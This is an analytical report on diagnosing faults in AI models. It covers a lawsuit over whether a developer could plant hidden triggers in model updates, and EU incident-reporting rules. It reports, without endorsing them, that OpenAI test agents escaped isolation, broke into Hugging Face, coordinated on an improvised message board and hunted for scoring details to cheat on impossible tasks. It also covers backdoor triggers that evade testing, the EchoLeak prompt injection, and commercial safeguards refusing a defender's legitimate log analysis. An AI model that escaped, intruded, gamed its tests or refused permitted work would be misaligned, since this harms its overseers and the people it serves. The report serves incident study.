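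Whether the model misbehaved is debatable. It seems to have refused what Anthropic designed it to refuse for the general public. By that standard, the root cause was the choice of a commercial model for a public health agency, and studying the weights would not have revealed it.

The government argued that the incident showed what it feared, because a guardrail had blocked a permitted use and lives might be at stake the next time. Lin replied that nothing in the record suggested that the CDC considered the restrictions malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's solution. The incident is good evidence that built-in restrictions can stop legitimate government work, but poor evidence that Anthropic would add such restrictions secretly.

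### The five steps on a classified network

A similar problem would be harder to diagnose on a classified network. Suppose an intelligence office uses Claude Gov to summarise foreign reports, and an analyst notices that some summaries turn a denial into a confirmation. Only the office can **detect** this, because no one else sees both the reports and the summaries. Its contractor can **reproduce** the error by running the same text through the same model, if somebody saved it.

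To **locate** the fault, the contractor can try an earlier version of the serving software or a plainer system prompt. It would also like to compare its results with a reference deployment at Anthropic, but it can't send secret reports there. The office could instead write unclassified imitations, which both sides would run:

- If the imitations fail in both places, the likely cause is the model or something else the two copies share.
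- If they fail only inside the network, the contractor's serving stack is the main suspect.
- If they fail in neither place, the imitations have probably lost whatever detail set off the error, and the office has to write better ones.

The last result could be common. An error that depends on an unusual name or the layout of a particular kind of report may disappear when somebody replaces the secret parts. The office would also have to make sure Anthropic was running the same version of Claude Gov with the same settings.

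If the fault is in the model, the contractor can't explain it without help from Anthropic, which has the training data and the records of what changed between versions. This is also the repair with the most steps, because Anthropic has to train a replacement, the cloud providers and the Department have to test it, and the Department has to install it. In the meantime, the office could return to an earlier version, if it kept one, or have a person check every summary.

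| Step | The Department and its contractors | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Yes, from the live answers | Only if the same fault appears in a copy it can see |
| Reproduce | Yes, if they saved the input | Only with an example it is allowed to see |
| Locate | Often, by changing one part at a time | Can supply reference outputs for unclassified tests |
| Explain | Faults in their own software and prompts | Faults in the model, from its training records |
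| Repair | Their own software; a return to an earlier version | A new model, which the Department has to test and install |

Secrecy alone does not force the two sides to work at such a distance. After 18 months of vetting, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance so that it could support classified projects. A cleared Anthropic engineer could perhaps sit beside the analyst and read the failing report. In the more limited support that Ramasamy described, the Department sends feedback and Anthropic responds.

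The litigation reveals little about whether other developers offer more. A memorandum from Hegseth in January 2026 requires the Department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", but this covers what the Department may do with the models, not what support developers must provide. The Northern District of California's order also mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was criticising a rival hours after losing his own government work. The order does not explain what the layer does or who can read its records, which would matter for diagnosis.

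### The argument about poisoned updates

After the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, it focused on future versions. Parloff (2026), who paraphrased the 30 July hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that James Harlow, for the government, compared Claude with a rifle. Harlow argued that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specification, but nobody can do that with a model, which is enormous and opaque. He added that Anthropic has privileged access to its models, and that the Department will keep needing the latest ones, each of which gives Anthropic another opportunity to add a guardrail without telling anyone.

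Lin asked whether drones were so different, since any shipment might contain hidden self-destruct software. Harlow answered that AI is even harder to inspect than ordinary software.

The auditing experiments support much of this argument. Investigators who could search a model's training data did far better than those who could not. But the rifle comparison overstates how much the developer knows. Anthropic can't take Claude apart and check it against a specification either. Its main advantage is that it has records of how it trained the model.

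Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that all of this is true of every frontier model developer. He also argued that a real saboteur would have promised the Department anything and done the damage quietly, instead of taking a public stand over two restrictions. This is a fair point about the company's leadership, but it is less reassuring about a rogue employee or an intruder who tampers with the training data, since such a person would have no part in the negotiations.

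Lin accepted that many suppliers of defence technology could try to add unwanted functions "without detection, if they wanted to". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the Department's loss of trust distinguished Anthropic. Lin found that the company's contract demands, its statements to the press and one executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation gave no concrete reason to expect sabotage. The Department itself decides when to install future versions of Claude.

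The government's best answer is that trust matters more when inspection is difficult. A buyer who can't check a product has to rely on the seller, and may reasonably be quicker to drop one it has fallen out with. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier, but did not allow it to label this one a saboteur because of a dispute.

### The appeals court's different answer

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Department by two votes to one under a different statute. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate".

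*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains how much that difference mattered. The majority decided that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so the case depended on what Anthropic does, not why it does it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable.

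The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude, noting that they had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had worried at the hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

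Unpredictability and built-in restrictions are separate problems. Any large language model is unpredictable, so changing supplier would not remove the first problem. Restrictions do vary between suppliers, and a military customer has good reason to care about them even if the supplier is honest. Thayer (2026) raises this second problem in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Department. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. However, the restrictions at the centre of the contract dispute were written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Department's systems.

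On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other, and the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

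In July Harlow had told Lin that the Department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. But Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Whether tests can find a hidden fault

Neither ruling answers the technical question behind the argument about updates. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's claim that the existing tests would catch a planted vulnerability. Anthropic supported that claim with a declaration from its own executive, and the lack of a rebuttal doesn't show how well the tests work. Lin also remarked that many suppliers could add functions without detection, which suggests that she did not think tests catch everything.

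Whether a test can find a fault depends on how the fault is hidden. The government's own example, a guardrail that reflects Anthropic's moral views, should be among the easiest to find. The Department knows which subjects Anthropic objects to, and it already tests models on realistic tasks. It can send the same prompts to the old and new versions. Suppose the old version refuses 1 per cent of 5,000 prompts about surveillance and the new one refuses 2 per cent. If both versions were equally likely to refuse, a gap that large would appear in only about one comparison in 25,000. The test would not show whether Anthropic intended the change, because a newly trained model differs from its predecessor in many unplanned ways.

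A model that still answered but did slightly worse work on certain subjects would be harder to catch. As with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, testers would need hundreds of graded answers for every subject they suspected. They would also need people who could recognise subtly bad intelligence analysis, which is harder than finding a security hole in a program.

A fault triggered only by a particular phrase could go undetected through almost any amount of ordinary testing. If 20,000 realistic prompts produce no failures, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 6,700 prompts of that kind, but they have learned almost nothing about prompts containing a phrase they never tried. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years.

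The attacker also has a problem, because Anthropic can't send prompts into the network. The trigger would have to be in something the Department itself gives the model, such as a date, a place name or a sentence in a public document that an analyst is likely to paste in. Realistic tests might include a common trigger by accident, so it may be discovered early, while a rare one may never appear when the attacker wants it.

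Research on planted faults, such as Lamerton and Roger's work on secret loyalties, gives little reason to rely on behavioural tests alone. The Department has a small advantage over the auditors in such experiments, since it knows which uses matter most to it and can test those heavily. But the auditors, unlike the Department, know that there may be something to find.

The Department also told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and Lin observed that it did not claim to have found any. The absence of a reported finding is mildly reassuring about crude tampering, but it is much weaker evidence against a well-hidden trigger.

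A host that holds the model's files could also scan the weights for planted triggers, although a skilled attacker may be able to evade the scan. The evaluations Ramasamy described test behaviour, and the order does not specify whether Anthropic's terms would let the Department or its contractors examine the weights. Harlow told Lin that the Department could not look "beneath the hood" of a model as it could with hardware. He may have meant that nobody can do this well, or that the Department lacks the permission, tools or staff to try. The first would be a limit of the technology, but a contract could help with the others.

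The Department can also reduce the danger by delaying the switch to a new version. It could run the new version beside the old one for several weeks, give both the same real work and have people investigate where the answers differ. This might still miss a rare trigger, but the old version would be ready if the new one failed. The drawback is that each week of comparison prolongs whatever faults the new version was supposed to repair.

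## European rules on logs, documentation and incident reports

Contracts mainly determine what Anthropic and the Department of War must tell each other about a fault. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 sets some such duties by law. It covers hospitals, banks and most public offices. It excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply on a classified network. Many of its rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank emergency patients or screen job applicants.

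### Providers, deployers and hosts

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and they include most large language models.

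Suppose a software company (the vendor) downloads an open-weight model about the size of Kimi K2, fine-tunes it on medical texts and builds it into a product that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A hospital runs the product on its own machines. The model's developer is the model's provider, the vendor is the product's provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

The hospital is also the host, but the Act has no category for hosts. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, any of whom might rent machines from someone else. If the vendor ran the product on a cloud company's servers, the cloud company would probably count as a supplier, and the two would have to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the cloud company gives. The Act uses "operator" for almost everyone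 in the chain, including the provider.

An organisation can become a provider without training a model. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would become a provider in the third way. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its assessment before sale and it affects the product's compliance or purpose. A hospital might therefore also become the provider if it compressed the model's weights to save memory and this made the advice less accurate.

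The vendor's fine-tuning makes it responsible for the product, but not for the underlying model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A common estimate of that computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

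Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all of those parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

When somebody else becomes the provider of a system, the first provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore refuse to help the hospital if its terms of use included a sentence to that effect.

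### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026. By October, only one of the missing standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated by its research service).

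| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Build in logging and write instructions (Articles 12 and 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitor the system, keep logs and give notice of incidents (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same dates |
| Help a new provider (Article 25) | The first provider | The same dates |
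| Investigate and report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider of a high-risk system | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Document a model for companies that build on it (Article 53) | Developer of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 |
| Report serious incidents involving the most capable models (Article 55) | Developer of such a model | 2 August 2025 |

Companies probably do not have to file incident reports under Article 73 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* fits this reading, since it lists the high-risk rules under 2027 and 2028. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the article's own start date as 2 August 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows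 that the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. It released a draft for comment that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and does not seem to have published a final version since. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns.

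If the vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its product before the high-risk rules start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So that all the duties apply, suppose the vendor launches its product in September 2028 and the hospital's incident happens that November.

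### Instructions and logs

Before the sale, the vendor must write instructions for use that state, among other things, how accurate the product is, which known circumstances could make it dangerous, what hardware and maintenance it needs, and how the hospital can collect and interpret its logs. The hospital must follow these instructions, so the vendor can specify a version of the serving software and later check whether the hospital was running it. But the vendor doesn't have to supply test questions with expected answers, which would let the hospital check its own copy.

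The Act also requires the product to record events automatically, in a way that helps people recognise risks and monitor the product. It sets minimum contents for these records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. On a lenient reading, a triage log with the time, the patient's number and the urgency score might be enough, but it would be almost useless for reproducing a fault because it would not contain the exact input. A future standard could fill this gap.

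### The hospital's notice

In November, the vendor sends out an update that replaces the model with the developer's newest release. A few days later, a nurse notices that the product is rating some patients with chest pain as non-urgent. One of them has a heart attack in the waiting room and suffers lasting damage.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to monitor the product and to stop using it if it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. Because the patient's injury is a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, for instance because the company has closed, the hospital must take over the reporting duties in Article 73.

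The hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough for a fault that staff notice within days, but perhaps not for one that makes the advice slightly worse for a year.

The hospital must report what happened, but it does not have to give the vendor its logs. Under the Act, vendors should collect data that customers "may" provide, but they have no right to demand the failing conversations. Those conversations contain health data, so the hospital also needs a lawful basis for sharing them. A contract signed before the incident could settle this. Without one, the legal work might take longer than the technical work.

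### The vendor's report and investigation

The vendor has to report the injury to the national authority as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the product caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets three outer limits:

- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if somebody has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

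The vendor can meet the deadline with an incomplete report, so it doesn't need to know the root cause by then. When the 15 days begin is less clear. They run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. This could mean that the vendor's 15 days begin when the hospital learns of the incident, or only that the hospital has the same limit when it has to report for itself. On the first reading, a hospital that waited a week to tell the vendor would leave it only eight days to report.

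After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the product in a way that could affect a later search for the causes, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. The safest course is to save the faulty version and experiment on a copy. The restriction on alterations binds only the vendor, so the hospital's own IT staff would not violate it if they reinstalled the server and wiped the evidence.

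Suppose the hospital shares 100 failing cases, with patients' names removed. The vendor runs them on its own machines and sees the same errors, which rules out the hospital's serving stack as the cause. It then tries the developer's new release without the vendor's fine-tuning, and the errors remain. They disappear with the previous release. The vendor has located the fault in the new weights but cannot explain it. It can now restore the old model, and it has to tell the other hospitals that use the product about the correction.

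A triage product will often also be a medical device, which may change the reporting route. In that case, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental-rights law, such as advice that discriminates against an ethnic group. The vendor instead reports the heart attack under medical-device law, which also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days and has a similar rule against altering the evidence. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, medical-device law already applies in December 2026. The Commission may reduce the AI Act's logging and instruction duties for such devices if device law protects patients equally well.

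### The exemption for open models

To explain the fault, the vendor needs the developer. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that build on it. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and its acceptable uses
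- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the relevant software versions and the tools needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

Details of the input format and software versions could help a host avoid malformed prompts like those that made Kimi K2's tool calls fail on vLLM, although the annex doesn't name chat templates. The annex also doesn't require the developer to list known faults or supply the training data itself.

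These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until 2027 to document models that were already on the market, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, but not to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released three days after the duties began.

An open model is usually exempt from this documentation. The exemption applies only if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU doesn't need a representative there either, so the vendor may have nobody local to contact.

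The exemption makes sense for a volunteer project that would struggle with the paperwork, and anyone can test published weights. But it doesn't suit the vendor's problem because, as with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, testing the weights can show that a model behaves badly but not which part of its training caused it.

Some downloadable models don't qualify for the open-source exemption. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is not open-source if companies above a certain size need separate permission to use the model. Meta's Llama 3 licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so Meta may have to document those models. The exemption also excludes models capable enough to pose "systemic risk".

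Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to sign a written agreement about information, technical access and other help. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. On a literal reading, the vendor therefore needs an agreement with a developer that may not know the vendor exists. The developer might put standard terms in its licence, but the Act doesn't specify whether that would be enough. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, so the uncertainty could become expensive once the rule applies.

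The Act does not require the vendor to tell the developer about the fault either. The national authority has to notify the Commission of serious incidents, but another company using the same release in a different product may not learn of the fault until its own patients are at risk.

### Evidence that nobody has to share

The table shows what the parties in the hospital case must share under the AI Act. A contract could require more.

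| Evidence | Between the companies and the hospital | With the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| News of the incident | The hospital tells the vendor | The hospital and the vendor both report it |
| Logs of failing requests | No duty to share them | On request |
| Changes to the serving software | No general duty to announce them | On request, if somebody recorded them |
| Activations | No duty to record or share them | No specific duty to record them |
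| Reference outputs | No duty to supply them | The EU's AI Office can test the model itself |
| Training data for the open model | Only the published summary | The AI Office can demand information from the developer |

Authorities can therefore obtain evidence that neither the vendor nor the hospital can. A national authority can demand the data that the vendor used for fine-tuning. If it needs information about the underlying model to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to get that information from the developer. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

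The national authority must keep this information confidential, so the vendor might learn that the developer's training data was at fault without seeing the examples. The authority requests the information to establish whether the product broke the law, which does not always require a technical explanation. A developer that never had to write full documentation may also have little to hand over.

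When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises both. This exception matters less for hospitals, because national authorities still supervise regulated products such as medical devices.

### Incidents with the most capable models

The developer would have further duties if its model posed systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is over three times the estimate for Kimi K2. The Commission can also designate smaller models. Article 55 then requires the developer to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

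A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these are 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Latham & Watkins note that the draft guidance on high-risk systems does not cover these reports.

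The Code calls for a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs involved. With a downloaded model, only the host or the operator is likely to have these. The developer of a closed model on Amazon Bedrock would have similar trouble getting them. The Code encourages developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents, but it cannot oblige a hospital to report one. Companies that build on a model can get information from its developer more easily, because developers who sign the Code promise to answer these companies' reasonable requests, normally within 14 days.

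The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

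Lawyers and consultants disagree about when developers have to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the EU AI Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The Act's definitions leave room for doubt because they tie a serious incident to actual harm, so a near miss may not count. The Act also excludes testing before a model goes on the market.

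California requires only developers to report incidents. Its law SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state must also give the public a way to report these incidents. They include injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The heart attack in the waiting room would not normally qualify, and neither the hospital nor the vendor would have to report it under SB 53.

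## What developers could give hosts

Neither European nor Californian law requires developers to give hosts most of the evidence needed to diagnose a fault. When something goes wrong, hosts therefore depend on what developers have already published or agreed in a contract to provide.

### What practitioners lack

Gao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of what people who build software on other companies' models lack. They interviewed 16 practitioners, surveyed 86, and compared the practitioners' concerns with 874 failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI.

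The practitioners generally knew what could go wrong with a model, but often did too little about it when choosing a model and preparing to use it. Their main difficulty was a lack of guidance from policy and regulation, which affected every stage of development. They also lacked standard benchmarks and good methods for monitoring a model in use. Gao and colleagues want model developers to improve their documentation, and want researchers and policymakers to write a practical checklist.

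"Better documentation" is vague, and the study covered AI failures in general rather than how to diagnose particular ones. Actual faults are a better guide to what the documents should contain. The engineer who repaired Kimi K2 on vLLM needed to know that Moonshot's own service renamed old tool-call IDs and ran an Enforcer. A general description of K2's abilities and limits would probably have left out both details.

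### From possible causes to evidence

Ezell and colleagues list the possible causes of an incident involving an AI agent, then ask what evidence would test each one. They borrow this approach from industries such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last mistake.

| Category of cause | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
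| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, scaffolding | Human raters reward agreeable answers, and the model learns to flatter |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A support agent gives generic advice because a usage limit blocks its access to the customer's orders |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks an existing part of a program and builds a duplicate |

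Cognitive errors come last in the chain and usually have causes in the other two categories. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe patterns in what agents do, and it doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

The list of system factors largely omits the serving stack, where all three of Claude's faults in August 2025 arose. Ezell and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, but a host that used it as a checklist might overlook its own software.

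They want companies to keep three kinds of evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. An incident report would include only the less sensitive part, such as redacted logs, the exact model version, the temperature and random seed, and the names and versions of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep more sensitive evidence for investigators who ask for it. The rest includes the full inputs and outputs of every component, training records, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident.

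Ezell and colleagues judge that reasoning traces and records of the agent's actions help investigate all three categories of cause, while user prompts help only with contextual factors and change logs only with system factors. A host with excellent logs and no documentation could therefore learn a lot about what an agent encountered and did, but much less about how its training contributed to the failure.

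EchoLeak was a flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public notices described what happened but not why the model followed the email's instructions. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences. Investigators could then judge whether Microsoft's repair removed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

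### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 such evidence was divided between two companies. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI both developed and hosted the models, but the case raised a problem similar to that of remote hosting because Hugging Face, which detected the misbehaviour, had no access to them.

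Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a log of the intruder's activity containing more than 17,000 events. The company used the log to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It could not tell which model was responsible, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight.

OpenAI had the models, their written reasoning and the agents' messages to one another, but its technical report shows that it didn't at first connect any of this with Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials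 and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The two companies therefore made the connection by comparing a few credentials and a server name, without access to each other's systems. They might have made it sooner if they had exchanged such details on 17 July, though OpenAI had no reason then to suspect its own models.

OpenAI had also failed to pass information along internally. Responders to an alarm on 27 June found a message board that agents had improvised, but advised that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't appreciate how significant the agents' communication was.

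### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The requests contained large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead, which also kept the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company.

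Hugging Face advises other organisations to test a capable local model and have it ready before an incident. It adds that this advice is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. After the two companies made contact, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security defenders (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had needed that access a week earlier, though it may help with the next incident.

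### What METR could examine

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice to study more complete data, bringing the total to six days.

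METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. It also interviewed nine researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of this use went to experiments. OpenAI's security safeguards also interfered with METR's work until OpenAI gave the team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

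This access led to a better explanation of the break-in. On 21 July, OpenAI had described it as an attempt to obtain the solutions to a test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way and had started looking for ways to cheat. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own log.

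METR could not trace the behaviour any further back, because its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it removes the most direct way to reproduce what the model did.

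| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder do at Hugging Face? | Had its own log | Had the agents' transcripts | Read about 1,300 transcripts |
| Which models were responsible? | Unknown until OpenAI came forward | Known from 20 July, at least in outline | Known |
| Why did the agents do it? | Could only infer from their actions | Had their written reasoning | Had their written reasoning |
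| Would the main model do it again? | No access | Had the weights, but had locked them away | No access |
| How did training contribute? | No access | Had the training records | Outside the agreement |

METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. It warns that the agents made mistakes, some of which it probably didn't catch. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the account notes it.

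### Eleven things a developer could provide

The table lists items in the order a host would need them. "Inferred" marks an idea drawn from earlier cases, not from a published proposal.

| Item | Who proposes it or does it already | Step it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving recipe | Moonshot publishes part of one; full disclosure of hidden processing is inferred from Kimi K2 | Locate | Keeping it up to date; revealing some engineering |
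| Reference outputs | Moonshot publishes some; the token-level version is inferred from Kimi K2 | Locate | Small for open models |
| Conformance tests | Moonshot and OpenAI | Detect, locate | Chip time |
| Known failures | Inferred from Kimi K2; Gao and colleagues ask for better documentation generally | Detect, explain | Embarrassment and legal risk |
| Change logs | Ezell and colleagues | Explain | Staff time; trade secrets |
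| Log format | Ezell and colleagues; extra fields inferred from Claude's faults | Reproduce, locate | Storage and privacy |
| Monitors | Inferred from those OpenAI and Anthropic have built | Detect | Computing and false alarms |
| Staffed contact | Inferred from the Hugging Face case | Locate, repair | At least five people for round-the-clock cover |
| Earlier versions | Ezell and colleagues, for investigators | Reproduce, locate, repair | Storage and spare chips |
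| Training-data queries | Inferred from auditing experiments | Explain | Specialists' time |
| Secure access | Ezell and colleagues; OpenAI gave some to METR | Reproduce, explain | Staff time, computing and security |

### Before deployment

A serving recipe should include the chat template, the sampling settings, the precision of the weights and a version of the serving software known to work. It should also describe everything the developer's own service does to a request before it reaches the model, and to the answer afterwards. Developers are most likely to omit this last part, as with Moonshot's Enforcer and the repetition penalty on Qwen's official service.

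Reference outputs could take up very little space. Suppose a developer publishes 1,000 test conversations, averaging 1,000 tokens each. For each conversation, it gives the exact tokens that the model should receive and the probabilities of the 20 likeliest next tokens. At 4 bytes for each input token and 8 bytes for each of the 20 entries, the file needs

1,000 × (1,000 × 4 + 20 × 8) = 4,160,000 bytes

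or about 4 megabytes. A host would first compare the input tokens. A mismatch would reveal a fault in the template, or in how the serving software applied it, before the model had calculated anything. This would have exposed K2's missing ending immediately. If the inputs match but the probabilities don't, the host should suspect the weights, their compression or the calculation. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the developer would also have to publish how much the probabilities vary between its own machines.

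This check covers only part of the serving stack. Claude's compiler error arose later, when the software chose a token, and only at certain batch sizes. Conformance tests that check finished answers, such as the Kimi Vendor Verifier, are more likely to catch such a fault, particularly if the host runs them on its live service at busy times. A host could use the small reference file after every change and run the full tests, which take much longer, only for new models and major upgrades.

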